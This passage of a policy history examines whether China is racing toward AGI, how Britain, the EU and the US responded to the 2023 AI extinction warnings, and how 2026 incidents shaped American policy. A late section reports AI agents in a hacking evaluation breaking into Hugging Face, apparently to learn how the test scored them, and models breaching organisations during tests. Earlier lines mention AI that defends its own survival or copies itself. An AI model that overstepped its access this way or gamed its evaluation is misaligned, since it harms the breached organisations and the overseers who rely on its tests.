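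But the plan is competitive in tone. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, finds striking similarities with the American AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan refers to "fierce international competition" and to storming fortified positions, and it repeatedly calls for efforts to "accelerate". This language counts against the claim that only Americans talk about AI as a contest.

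### Whether the state has gathered computing power

A Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI would need one or a few developers to have a huge number of advanced chips. Liu, writing in Transformer, found no concerted government effort to centralise them. That is broadly right, but the Five-Year Plan does include a national computing network and a proposal to explore "ultra-large" computing clusters.

In the same DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that the network is meant to send computing work to wherever there is spare capacity. Local governments built data centres that nobody needed, and many organisations run their own small ones, so scarce chips stand idle. The plan also aims to make computing cheaper for small and medium-sized firms, whereas a crash programme would take chips away from them. The network could make it easier to requisition chips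 later, but it isn't evidence that anyone intends to.

### Evidence on the other side

Chinese company leaders have more ambitious goals than those in the official documents. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer contrasts this goal with their funding, noting that Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But funding may be a poor guide if Chinese laboratories can achieve more with less money, and in July 2026 the release of Moonshot AI's powerful Kimi K3 model caused an uproar among American policymakers.

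Some Chinese experts have also asked for a crash programme. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, proposed that China give AGI the same status as "two bombs, one satellite", the country's programme to build nuclear weapons and reach space. Like Feigenbaum in the 1980s, he is an adviser urging a national effort in his own field. The government did not adopt his proposal in its later plans. Zhu also doubts that larger language models lead to AGI, so even his programme would not have been a race along the American route.

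The Chinese state is certainly spending money. The notes to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* list a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that China invests as much in chipmaking every year as the United States does through the entire CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. But chips are useful for phones, cars and missiles as well as AGI, so we can't tell from these sums what the government is aiming at.

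China's armed forces give other countries a better reason to worry. According to the defence publisher Janes, the new Five-Year Plan prioritises the army's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI, unmanned vehicles and networked information. A neighbour such as Taiwan could reasonably fear this shift even though none of it requires AGI.

Public documents can't rule out a secret project. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons, though there are hints of it, such as the Reuters report (also listed in *The three main doctrines*) that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The shortage of chips is a stronger argument against a secret project, because one big enough to matter would take so much of China's supply that its own companies would notice.

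### China's own expert community

Chinese scientists have given warnings that sound much like Western ones. Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium. In 2020 Fang Bingxing, best known for designing China's internet censorship, described AI systems that would harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected these remarks in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They looked only for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so the collection can't show how common the view is. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close.

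Andrew Yao, also of Tsinghua, is the most eminent of the worried scientists and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He and Zhang have signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, private meetings that also include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In one statement, the signatories ask developers to spend at least a third of their research budget on safety, and governments to agree on red lines and shut down any AI system that crosses them. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, translates official texts and holds safety forums. Its reports are careful, but it has an interest in showing that Chinese safety work matters.

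Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, has the clearest formal role. He chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance, which wrote and published national principles in 2019. The principles are official, but companies don't have to obey them.

Influence on the later texts is harder to trace. In February 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, told providers of generative AI to be careful with models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. Much of the same document concerns banned political content. A few days later, participants in the International Dialogues met in Beijing and proposed red lines against some of the same abilities. Their statement can't have prompted the TC260 document, which came first, but the scientists had been making the argument for some time.

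That July, the Communist Party's Central Committee decided at its Third Plenum to set up an oversight system for AI *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. A month earlier, Xi Jinping had sent Yao a public letter of praise. The letter was about teaching and research, so it shows Yao's standing but not what he had told Xi about risk. In September, TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the future danger that AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

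One would expect this sequence if the scientists had influence, but also if officials had read the foreign research themselves or taken the idea from the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which China signed. No official has named a source, and Wasil and Durgin don't trace any effect on policy.

The next link, from Xi to the Five-Year Plan, is better documented. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi spoke about monitoring AI risks, early warning and emergency response, and Concordia AI shows that the plan closely repeats his language. Zheng Nanning, an AI scientist from Xi'an, lectured at that session, so at least one expert spoke to the whole leadership. Still, the plan's only concrete examples of risk are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

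Xi went further in July 2026, when he referred to "loss of control" of AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was his first known use of the phrase for AI specifically. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech disagree about why he used it. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks safety seemed remote to Chinese leaders while their models lagged, and that a country near the frontier needs to share international concerns if it wants to lead. Arcesati isn't sure Xi means what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase, because "control" in party language often includes political control. Neither explanation depends on advice from Yao or Zhang.

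Experts can have a voice without having much power. The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, brings together leading experts and began work in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government puts economic growth first and backs the association mainly to take part in global discussions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) also predicts that the association will have trouble turning its ambition into influence.

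### Testimony that American language hurts them

The best-known account of American framing doing harm comes from Samm Sacks, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a few days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant pointed out that the plan's first line announced a race for global dominance, and said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards.

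The timing is right, since Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) dates the conference to 26–28 July. The mechanism is also plausible, because a Chinese official who wants fewer rules can point to the American plan and ask why China should slow down, just as American lobbyists point to China. But this is one unnamed person's remark, and it reached print through Sacks, who already doubted the rivalry frame, in an article critical of it. The speaker may also have hoped to soften American policy, or found it safer to blame Washington than Beijing. The remark was made within days of the plan's release, before anyone could have seen the plan's effects.

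The American race frame probably did not silence China's safety advocates, since AI safety kept gaining prominence in official texts. During that same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance. Eight months later the Five-Year Plan contained far more about AI safety than its predecessor, and a year later Xi gave his speech. Safeguards might still have gone further without the American language, and official phrases are easier to adopt than strict rules.

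The Carnegie Endowment lists hawkish attitudes in both countries among the obstacles to cooperation between their safety institutes. One public example on the American side came in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives attacked him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project said lawmakers like him were walking into Chinese propaganda.

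### Chip controls and words

American export controls have affected Chinese policy much more visibly than American speeches have. China wrote its 14th Five-Year Plan before the controls of 2022 and its 15th after them. Paul Triolo compares the two plans in DigiChina's collection and finds the 15th sharper and more concerned with security, with an unprecedented emphasis on self-reliance in critical technology. Schaefer says the controls also drove China's push to use computing power efficiently.

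A comparison of two plans can't isolate the cause, because ChatGPT also appeared between them and would have raised AI's importance anyway. China had also wanted its own chip industry for decades. But the demand for chips and software that no foreigner can cut off is a much more natural response to being cut off than to the release of a chatbot.

Specialists disagree about whether the controls have helped or hurt Chinese AI. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the controls are at least as likely to have spurred innovation as contained it. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, agree that the shortage is real but saw an industry adapting to it. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* expects a snowball effect, in which each American restriction leads China to look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps over Taiwan.

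An American official's words have reportedly influenced Chinese policy in at least one case. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that America would sell China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the next month that Chinese regulators had then discouraged companies from buying the chip, partly because senior leaders found the remark insulting. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing had other reasons to favour Chinese chips. If the report is accurate, it is better evidence that American framing changes Chinese behaviour than anything said in Shanghai, though the remark was about dependence, not AGI.

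American rhetoric is also hard to separate from export controls, because framing AI as a race helped win support for them. The state-run Global Times' *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* treats the two as one, comparing talk of a Chinese AI threat to the Cold War embargo that kept advanced technology from communist countries. American framing therefore probably reaches Beijing mostly through the policies it helps justify.

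### Rivalry, misreading or self-fulfilling race

Ordinary rivalry explains most of this record. China wants a leading AI industry, a modern army and a large say in the rules, all of which a government could want without believing in superintelligence. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, reports that Xi used the 2026 conference to claim a leading role in setting global standards.

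There is good evidence that Washington has misread China, but only on whether the state is leading a race to AGI. As of late 2026, no public plan, budget or allocation of chips shows such a race. American officials are right that China competes hard in AI, but those who say it is racing for a decisive strategic advantage are guessing, and the guess matters because it makes restraint look pointless.

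The evidence for a self-fulfilling race is weaker and mostly indirect. The controls appear to have strengthened China's push for self-reliance, so American fear has helped make China a more determined competitor in chips, but nobody has shown that it has made China a competitor for AGI. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may yet feel compelled to race. This is a forecast, but the new AGI clause and Moonshot's progress make it somewhat more plausible than it was in 2017.

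Better evidence would come from Chinese decisions that are hard to fake. If Beijing took chips from many companies and gave them to one laboratory, or stopped its best developers from publishing their models, the forecast would start to look right. Media reports in 2026 suggested that some limits on foreign access to Chinese models were under discussion, but in Shanghai Xi repeated his support for open models.

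## What governments did with the extinction warnings of 2023

Western leaders began talking about losing control of AI in the spring of 2023, three years before Xi Jinping did. Experts published two short warnings that spring, a few months after ChatGPT's release. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute also asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", a line that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote in a critical review of such claims. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction.

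No government adopted the specific remedy that the pause letter proposed. Heads of government soon quoted the extinction statement, which proposed no remedy. Quoting it committed them to nothing, so their later actions are better evidence of its influence.

### Britain

A week after the pause letter, the UK Government published a white paper that proposed light regulation. Existing regulators would apply general principles that had no legal force. A central unit would monitor wider dangers, including existential risks from AGI, which the government called "high impact but low probability".

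On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he surprised them by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety didn't publish that declaration until six days later. Sunak may have seen it early, or the two people who described the meeting to TIME may have misremembered the order of events. Either way, its publication can't have started the change in British policy, because the joint text in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) came out on the day of the meeting and already listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. The forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI* pointed out this wording.

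Sunak's advisers included several people who took these threats seriously. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the Financial Times in April about a race to "God-like AI". In June he became chair of a new £100 million taskforce. The government had first intended it to build Britain's own AI capability, but under Hogarth it focused on safety, and Yoshua Bengio joined as an adviser. In August Sunak chose the investor Matt Clifford and the diplomat Jonathan Black to prepare an international summit, as Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) records. Clifford had urged supporters of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as one of its main causes, to take government jobs. He also told them that hyping the apocalypse rarely worked on policymakers.

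By October Sunak was quoting the extinction statement himself. But in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) still called loss of control one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people not to lose sleep over it. His estimate of the danger had barely changed since the white paper, but he was now prepared to do more about it, even though he thought it unlikely. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an international panel of experts, but said Britain would not "rush to regulate".

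Before the summit at Bletchley Park in November, Sunak pressed other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). At the summit, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration that warned of "catastrophic" harm but didn't mention extinction.

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) examines the ideas policymakers used and finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The white paper makes this one of the better cases for studying policymakers' ideas, because it shows what the government thought just before the alarm spread. But ChatGPT had also impressed officials directly, and Sunak wanted an international role for Britain. Joe White, the British technology envoy to the United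 States, told ITPro Today that Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7. Haydn Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre on existential risk, said that such groups had petitioned the government for years without getting any better at it, and he thought the world had simply got worse.

The experts' influence also had limits. In July the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, presented Downing Street with a paper that explored licensing the most powerful models. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* reminded the government that concern about risks to society had grown since March. Instead of licensing, the government adopted testing, which it could pay for without passing a law or quarrelling with the companies.

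The institute had roughly ten times the budget of its American counterpart, TIME reports, and by January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. It had no power to compel companies to cooperate. Officials asked for model weights, the companies refused, and the two sides settled on tests through a chat interface that the companies agreed not to log. The institute often kept its results secret, and it didn't say whether companies had acted on them. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said that its tests could find dangers but couldn't certify that a model was safe.

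### The European Union

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement to the European Parliament. She used it to argue for a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel (ANSA, 2023). She did not ask for changes to the EU's AI Act, then in its final negotiations. She called the Act a blueprint for the whole world and wanted it adopted as soon as possible (Mangin, *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative to open up EU high-performance*).

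The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the warnings, as a law about particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Parliamentary committees voted to add duties for the makers of general-purpose models on 11 May 2023, before the extinction statement was published. The pause letter may have helped. Twelve members of the Parliament responded to it in April 2023 by promising rules for very powerful AI, though they found parts of the letter alarmist. But the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, had been lobbying for rules on general-purpose AI since 2021, and its work on the text of the Act probably had more influence.

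These duties nearly disappeared in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on such models. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect. The compromise kept light duties for most general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Makers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The law's preamble mentions problems of human control, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and discrimination.

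Part of the humanity frame entered European law, but we can't tell how from von der Leyen's speech. The experts had more say over the details. Bareis and colleagues note that Bengio later chaired a working group on the code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

### The United States

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate committee to regulate AI and proposed licences for the most capable models. According to Verdict, he appeared voluntarily, and Senator Dick Durbin called his appearance "historic". In July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by leading companies. O'Shaughnessy (2023) objects in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that the commitments covered only models more powerful than any yet released, which excused companies from responsibility for the products they were already selling.

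Senator Chuck Schumer held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, between September and December 2023. One was about preventing "doomsday scenarios", and the others covered subjects such as jobs, elections and copyright. The roadmap that followed in May 2024 called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI, but Congress passed no general safety law.

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to impose reporting rules on AI companies. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government, share its safety test results and explain how it protected the model's weights. Most of the order dealt with other subjects, including discrimination, fraud, workers and immigration. Two days later in London, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it isn't existential for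 an old man when he loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

Biden's own worries about AI had several sources. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and learned about voice cloning. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a murderous AI, which Reed said gave the president more to worry about.

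In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, was paying for more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics saw the fellows as part of a network that steered officials towards remote dangers and towards rules that suited the leading laboratories. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellowships existed to promote particular policies.

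In December Politico reported that staff at the RAND Corporation had helped draft the executive order, including its reporting requirements. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and its president was Jason Matheny, formerly of CSET and Biden's White House. RAND confirmed that its staff had contributed and said its purpose was to get research to policymakers.

The report about RAND is much stronger evidence of influence than the one about the fellows, because drafting help connects particular experts to a particular text, while a fellow may spend a year answering a senator's letters. But the report doesn't show that RAND changed the president's mind.

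### The reversal

Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that worrying about safety would not win the future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

Days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or free speech, though Clifford had told a House of Commons committee in 2023 that unacceptable bias was a safety risk. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Both institutes kept testing for risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, so concern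 about misuse and security replaced much of the earlier concern about a threat to humanity.

Britain's new Labour government postponed the binding rules it had promised for the most powerful models. The New Statesman (2026) traces the government's commitment to AI to a cabinet meeting in November 2024, when ministers were facing budget cuts. Their guest was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had briefed Sunak on existential threats the year before. The government now wanted AI to help with its own problems, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it needed "a sense of humility" towards the big technology companies, as Shearer and Davies recount.

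### Whether alarm caused the backlash

| | Use of the humanity frame in 2023 | Change of leaders | Industry pressure | Result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Heavy, from the prime minister down | Labour, July 2024 | Companies could withdraw access and investment | Institute renamed, promised law delayed |
| United States | One concern among many | Trump, January 2025 | Investors campaigned against the rules | Order revoked, institute renamed |
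| European Union | Quoted by the Commission's president | None at the top | Strong, especially in France and Germany | Rules for powerful models in force |

The sharpest reversal came in the United States, where Biden's executive order had mostly concerned things other than extinction. Britain, where alarm had been greatest, kept its institute, so alarm alone does not explain the backlash. The simplest explanation for the American reversal is the election. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, saying it imposed left-wing ideas, and Trump revoked it on the same day as dozens of Biden's other actions.

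A weak economy, dependence on American companies and the changed attitude in Washington explain Britain's retreat better than its election does, because the party that won had wanted more regulation than the party that lost.

Alarm may have contributed indirectly. The executive order gave wealthy opponents a target, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz named Biden's AI policy among their reasons for backing Trump in 2024, though they also complained about taxes and cryptocurrency rules. But any serious regulation makes enemies, and the order would have made them even if officials had justified it as a response to fraud and bias. Elections and industry pressure explain more of what happened than alarm does, though three cases can't support a firmer conclusion.

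### Whether the warnings served the companies

Critics who thought talk of extinction advertised the companies' products also feared it would let the companies write the rules, because only they would seem to know enough. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), a report by the British campaign group The Citizens, blamed the Bletchley agenda on the combined influence of big technology companies and effective altruism, and said the companies stood to gain by shifting attention away from current harms. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and other AI companies, and Byline Times (2023) asked whether public money might end up serving private interests. It also reported the government's reply that Hogarth had a duty to identify and address any conflicts of interest.

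Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK Government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* accepts that people could reasonably see the appointment as unfair access, and notes his assurance that he wouldn't advise on British policy. The job makes it harder to dismiss the suspicion that Anthropic influenced him in 2023, though it doesn't show that the company did.

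A more careful version of the criticism concerns who decides how much danger is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis and thought technical experts should estimate a risk while society decided how much of it to tolerate. They object that laboratories and AI safety groups now do both. This criticism fits Britain in 2023, when companies decided what the institute could inspect.

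Defenders reply that many of the people who warned had nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and Bengio is a university professor. Michael Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before today's laboratories existed, and that many of its grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections.

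The companies' later behaviour gives both sides some support. If they had wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, they should have welcomed such rules when legislators proposed them, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* observes that Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months. This counts against the idea that the companies planned to capture regulators through licensing. It fits a simpler explanation, that they liked being consulted and liked rules only if they were voluntary or far off.

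### Whether it was a technology panic

Other critics saw the alarm of 2023 as one more technology panic. Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology rules, argued in May 2023 that fears about a new technology tend to rise quickly, then fade as people get used to it. They compared generative AI to earlier inventions that had frightened people and advised governments to wait.

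Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found a fragmented literature that made bold claims with little support. Many writers treated AI as a humanlike rival and ignored the companies, infrastructure and politics that real systems depend on. This criticism of the papers is fair, but it doesn't show that the case for concern is weak as a whole. The researchers searched two journal databases, which were likely to miss the preprints, conference papers and laboratory reports in which much technical research on AI safety appears.

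Fear rose and fell roughly as Grady and Castro expected, at least among politicians. But this pattern isn't evidence of whether a danger is real, because attention to real dangers also fades when nothing happens for a year or two. Governments also didn't act as though they had panicked. Sunak refused to legislate, the European rules were already in preparation, and the American government's order sought information from companies without stopping any of them from training a model.

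### Warnings that attracted builders

The most serious charge is that warnings made long before 2023 sped up AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky has written since the early 2000s that superintelligence could kill everyone, and some people who read him or Nick Bostrom went on to build or finance the technology they had been warned about. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

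Altman may have been teasing a critic, so the founders' other statements are a useful check.

DeepMind's history supports his claim only in part. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to organise. But Hassabis traces his interest in AI to playing chess and programming games as a child, and Legg has credited his own to the optimistic forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Legg did take the danger seriously, and in 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century. Worry about AI also drew investors. Elon Musk said he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, and another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk.

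The evidence is strongest for OpenAI. In early 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he recommended Bostrom's book on the subject. That May he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This was the trust dilemma applied to companies instead of states. He and Musk founded OpenAI with several others that December.

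Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over how it handled safety. They have since argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Tallinn led the company's first big funding round but has since questioned whether investing in such labs was wise.

This looks like a backfire by the warners' own standard, and the testimony is better than for most cases in this history because it comes from the people who acted. Still, the effect is easy to exaggerate. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and companies would have found uses for it even if nobody had feared extinction. The warnings probably affected who led the field and may have brought large models forward by some years, though nobody can say how many. They also drew in most of the people who now work on making AI safe,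 including some who test models for governments.

### What survived

Some of what governments built in 2023 lasted after the alarm faded. Britain's institute kept its staff and its access to models. Its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name but kept its agreements with companies, and the EU's duties for the most powerful models took effect in August 2025. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to identify and manage AI risks. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) notes that many of them have since reported on their practices through the OECD.

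Sunak's proposal for a panel led to the International AI Safety Report. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The reports review what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and which technical measures might reduce them. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, but the AI report's writers have the final say over its contents. This makes the report faster to produce and more independent, but also easier for governments to ignore, since they never approved the text. Bengio told TIME that the United States had declined to endorse the 2026 edition.

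None of these bodies can order a company to stop. *Breaking the deadlock* (Wilkinson, 2026) proposes giving the institutes formal powers to respond to an AI crisis, with trigger conditions governments would agree on beforehand.

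## What changed when warnings came with incidents

In 2023 experts warned governments mainly about AI systems that did not exist yet. By autumn 2026 they could point to a model that finds security holes in everyday software and to AI agents that had broken into real companies. The two years allow a rough before-and-after comparison, but the American president, the models and the public mood also changed between them.

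### Focusing events

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, is the standard account of how a sudden harm changes policy. Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Officials and companies can often play down a problem before outsiders hear about it, but after a disaster they have no time to do so, and a policy window opens for people who want change.

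Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that harm alone is not enough to change policy. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and passed a law the next year. Earthquakes led to more policy than hurricanes, partly because seismologists and engineers had proposals ready. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant mostly gave two entrenched sides more to argue about.

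### A hacking model and a delayed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected partners access so they could repair their systems first. Mythos only partly fits Birkland's definition, because it revealed a danger without hurting anyone. But engineers could confirm that the flaws were real, whereas in 2023 nobody could check a forecast of extinction.

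Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, report that the administration had mostly left AI companies alone until Mythos appeared. Officials then drafted an order inviting companies to show the government their most powerful models up to 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day. He said the order "gets in the way" and that the United States was "leading China, we're leading everybody".

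David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly phoned the president that morning and warned that the order would hurt America in its race with China. The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?* collects the competing accounts. The Washington Post also named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as callers, but Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards.

Sacks accepted that Mythos was a real concern, but complained that "AI ideologues or doomers" were exploiting it to create permanent new machinery in Washington. That is a hostile description of what Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do. Sacks and other critics also argued that companies would treat a voluntary review as compulsory, and Sacks added that a later president could abuse it, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*. Officials answered that the order would not bind a later president.

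Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after the postponement. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft leaked in May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, identifies two notable changes. The government's early access fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the officials to be consulted. The argument about China may have weakened the order, but it didn't stop it. Some companies had already asked for 14 days before Sacks phoned, so his call can't fully explain the shorter period.

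The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the misuse-security frame when it promises to defend computer systems against adversaries and criminals, and the race frame when it promises to enhance "our global AI dominance". It does not mention losing control of AI, discrimination or job losses. The order requires federal agencies to strengthen their cyber defences, but rules out using its review scheme to create a mandatory licence for new models.

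Officials may have gone further than the text soon afterward. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had made themselves until then. The report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases. If the sources are right, Sacks's prediction about a voluntary scheme came true within seven weeks.

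The order also lets the National Security Agency use a classified test to decide which models the order covers, so outside experts cannot check the threshold that triggers a review. Leicht had predicted that secrecy would exclude these experts once AI became a security matter.

### The break-in and the calls to slow down

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

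These incidents fit Birkland's definition better than Mythos does, because they were sudden and had identifiable victims. But companies still partly controlled when the public learned the details. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and the fullest reports came out only in late August.

The incidents also supported a different warning, that people could lose control of AI. Mythos showed what a criminal could do with a powerful model, but no criminal directed the agents that entered Hugging Face. People who feared losing control had relied mostly on arguments and laboratory experiments, and now they had an example involving a real company.

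By September the debate had turned to the speed of development. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for restraint, as did Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, and Musk posted that "Dario is right".

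Trump was unmoved. By 14 September he had replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported little agreement among legislators.

### Talks with China and a voluntary accord

On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The arrangement draws on the humanity frame by treating some AI dangers as a problem the two rivals share, but it does not limit what either country can build.

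Zuckerberg began thinking about an industry pledge during the summit's state dinner for Xi, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner and then drafted the text.

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company promised to monitor its models, appoint a team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. The accord covers cyber, biological and chemical threats and asks for controls to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

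That last request is new. The June order addressed people who use AI to break into computers, while the September accord also addresses models that do so unprompted. This change is probably the clearest effect of the summer's incidents on a White House document, though a company head reportedly wrote the draft.

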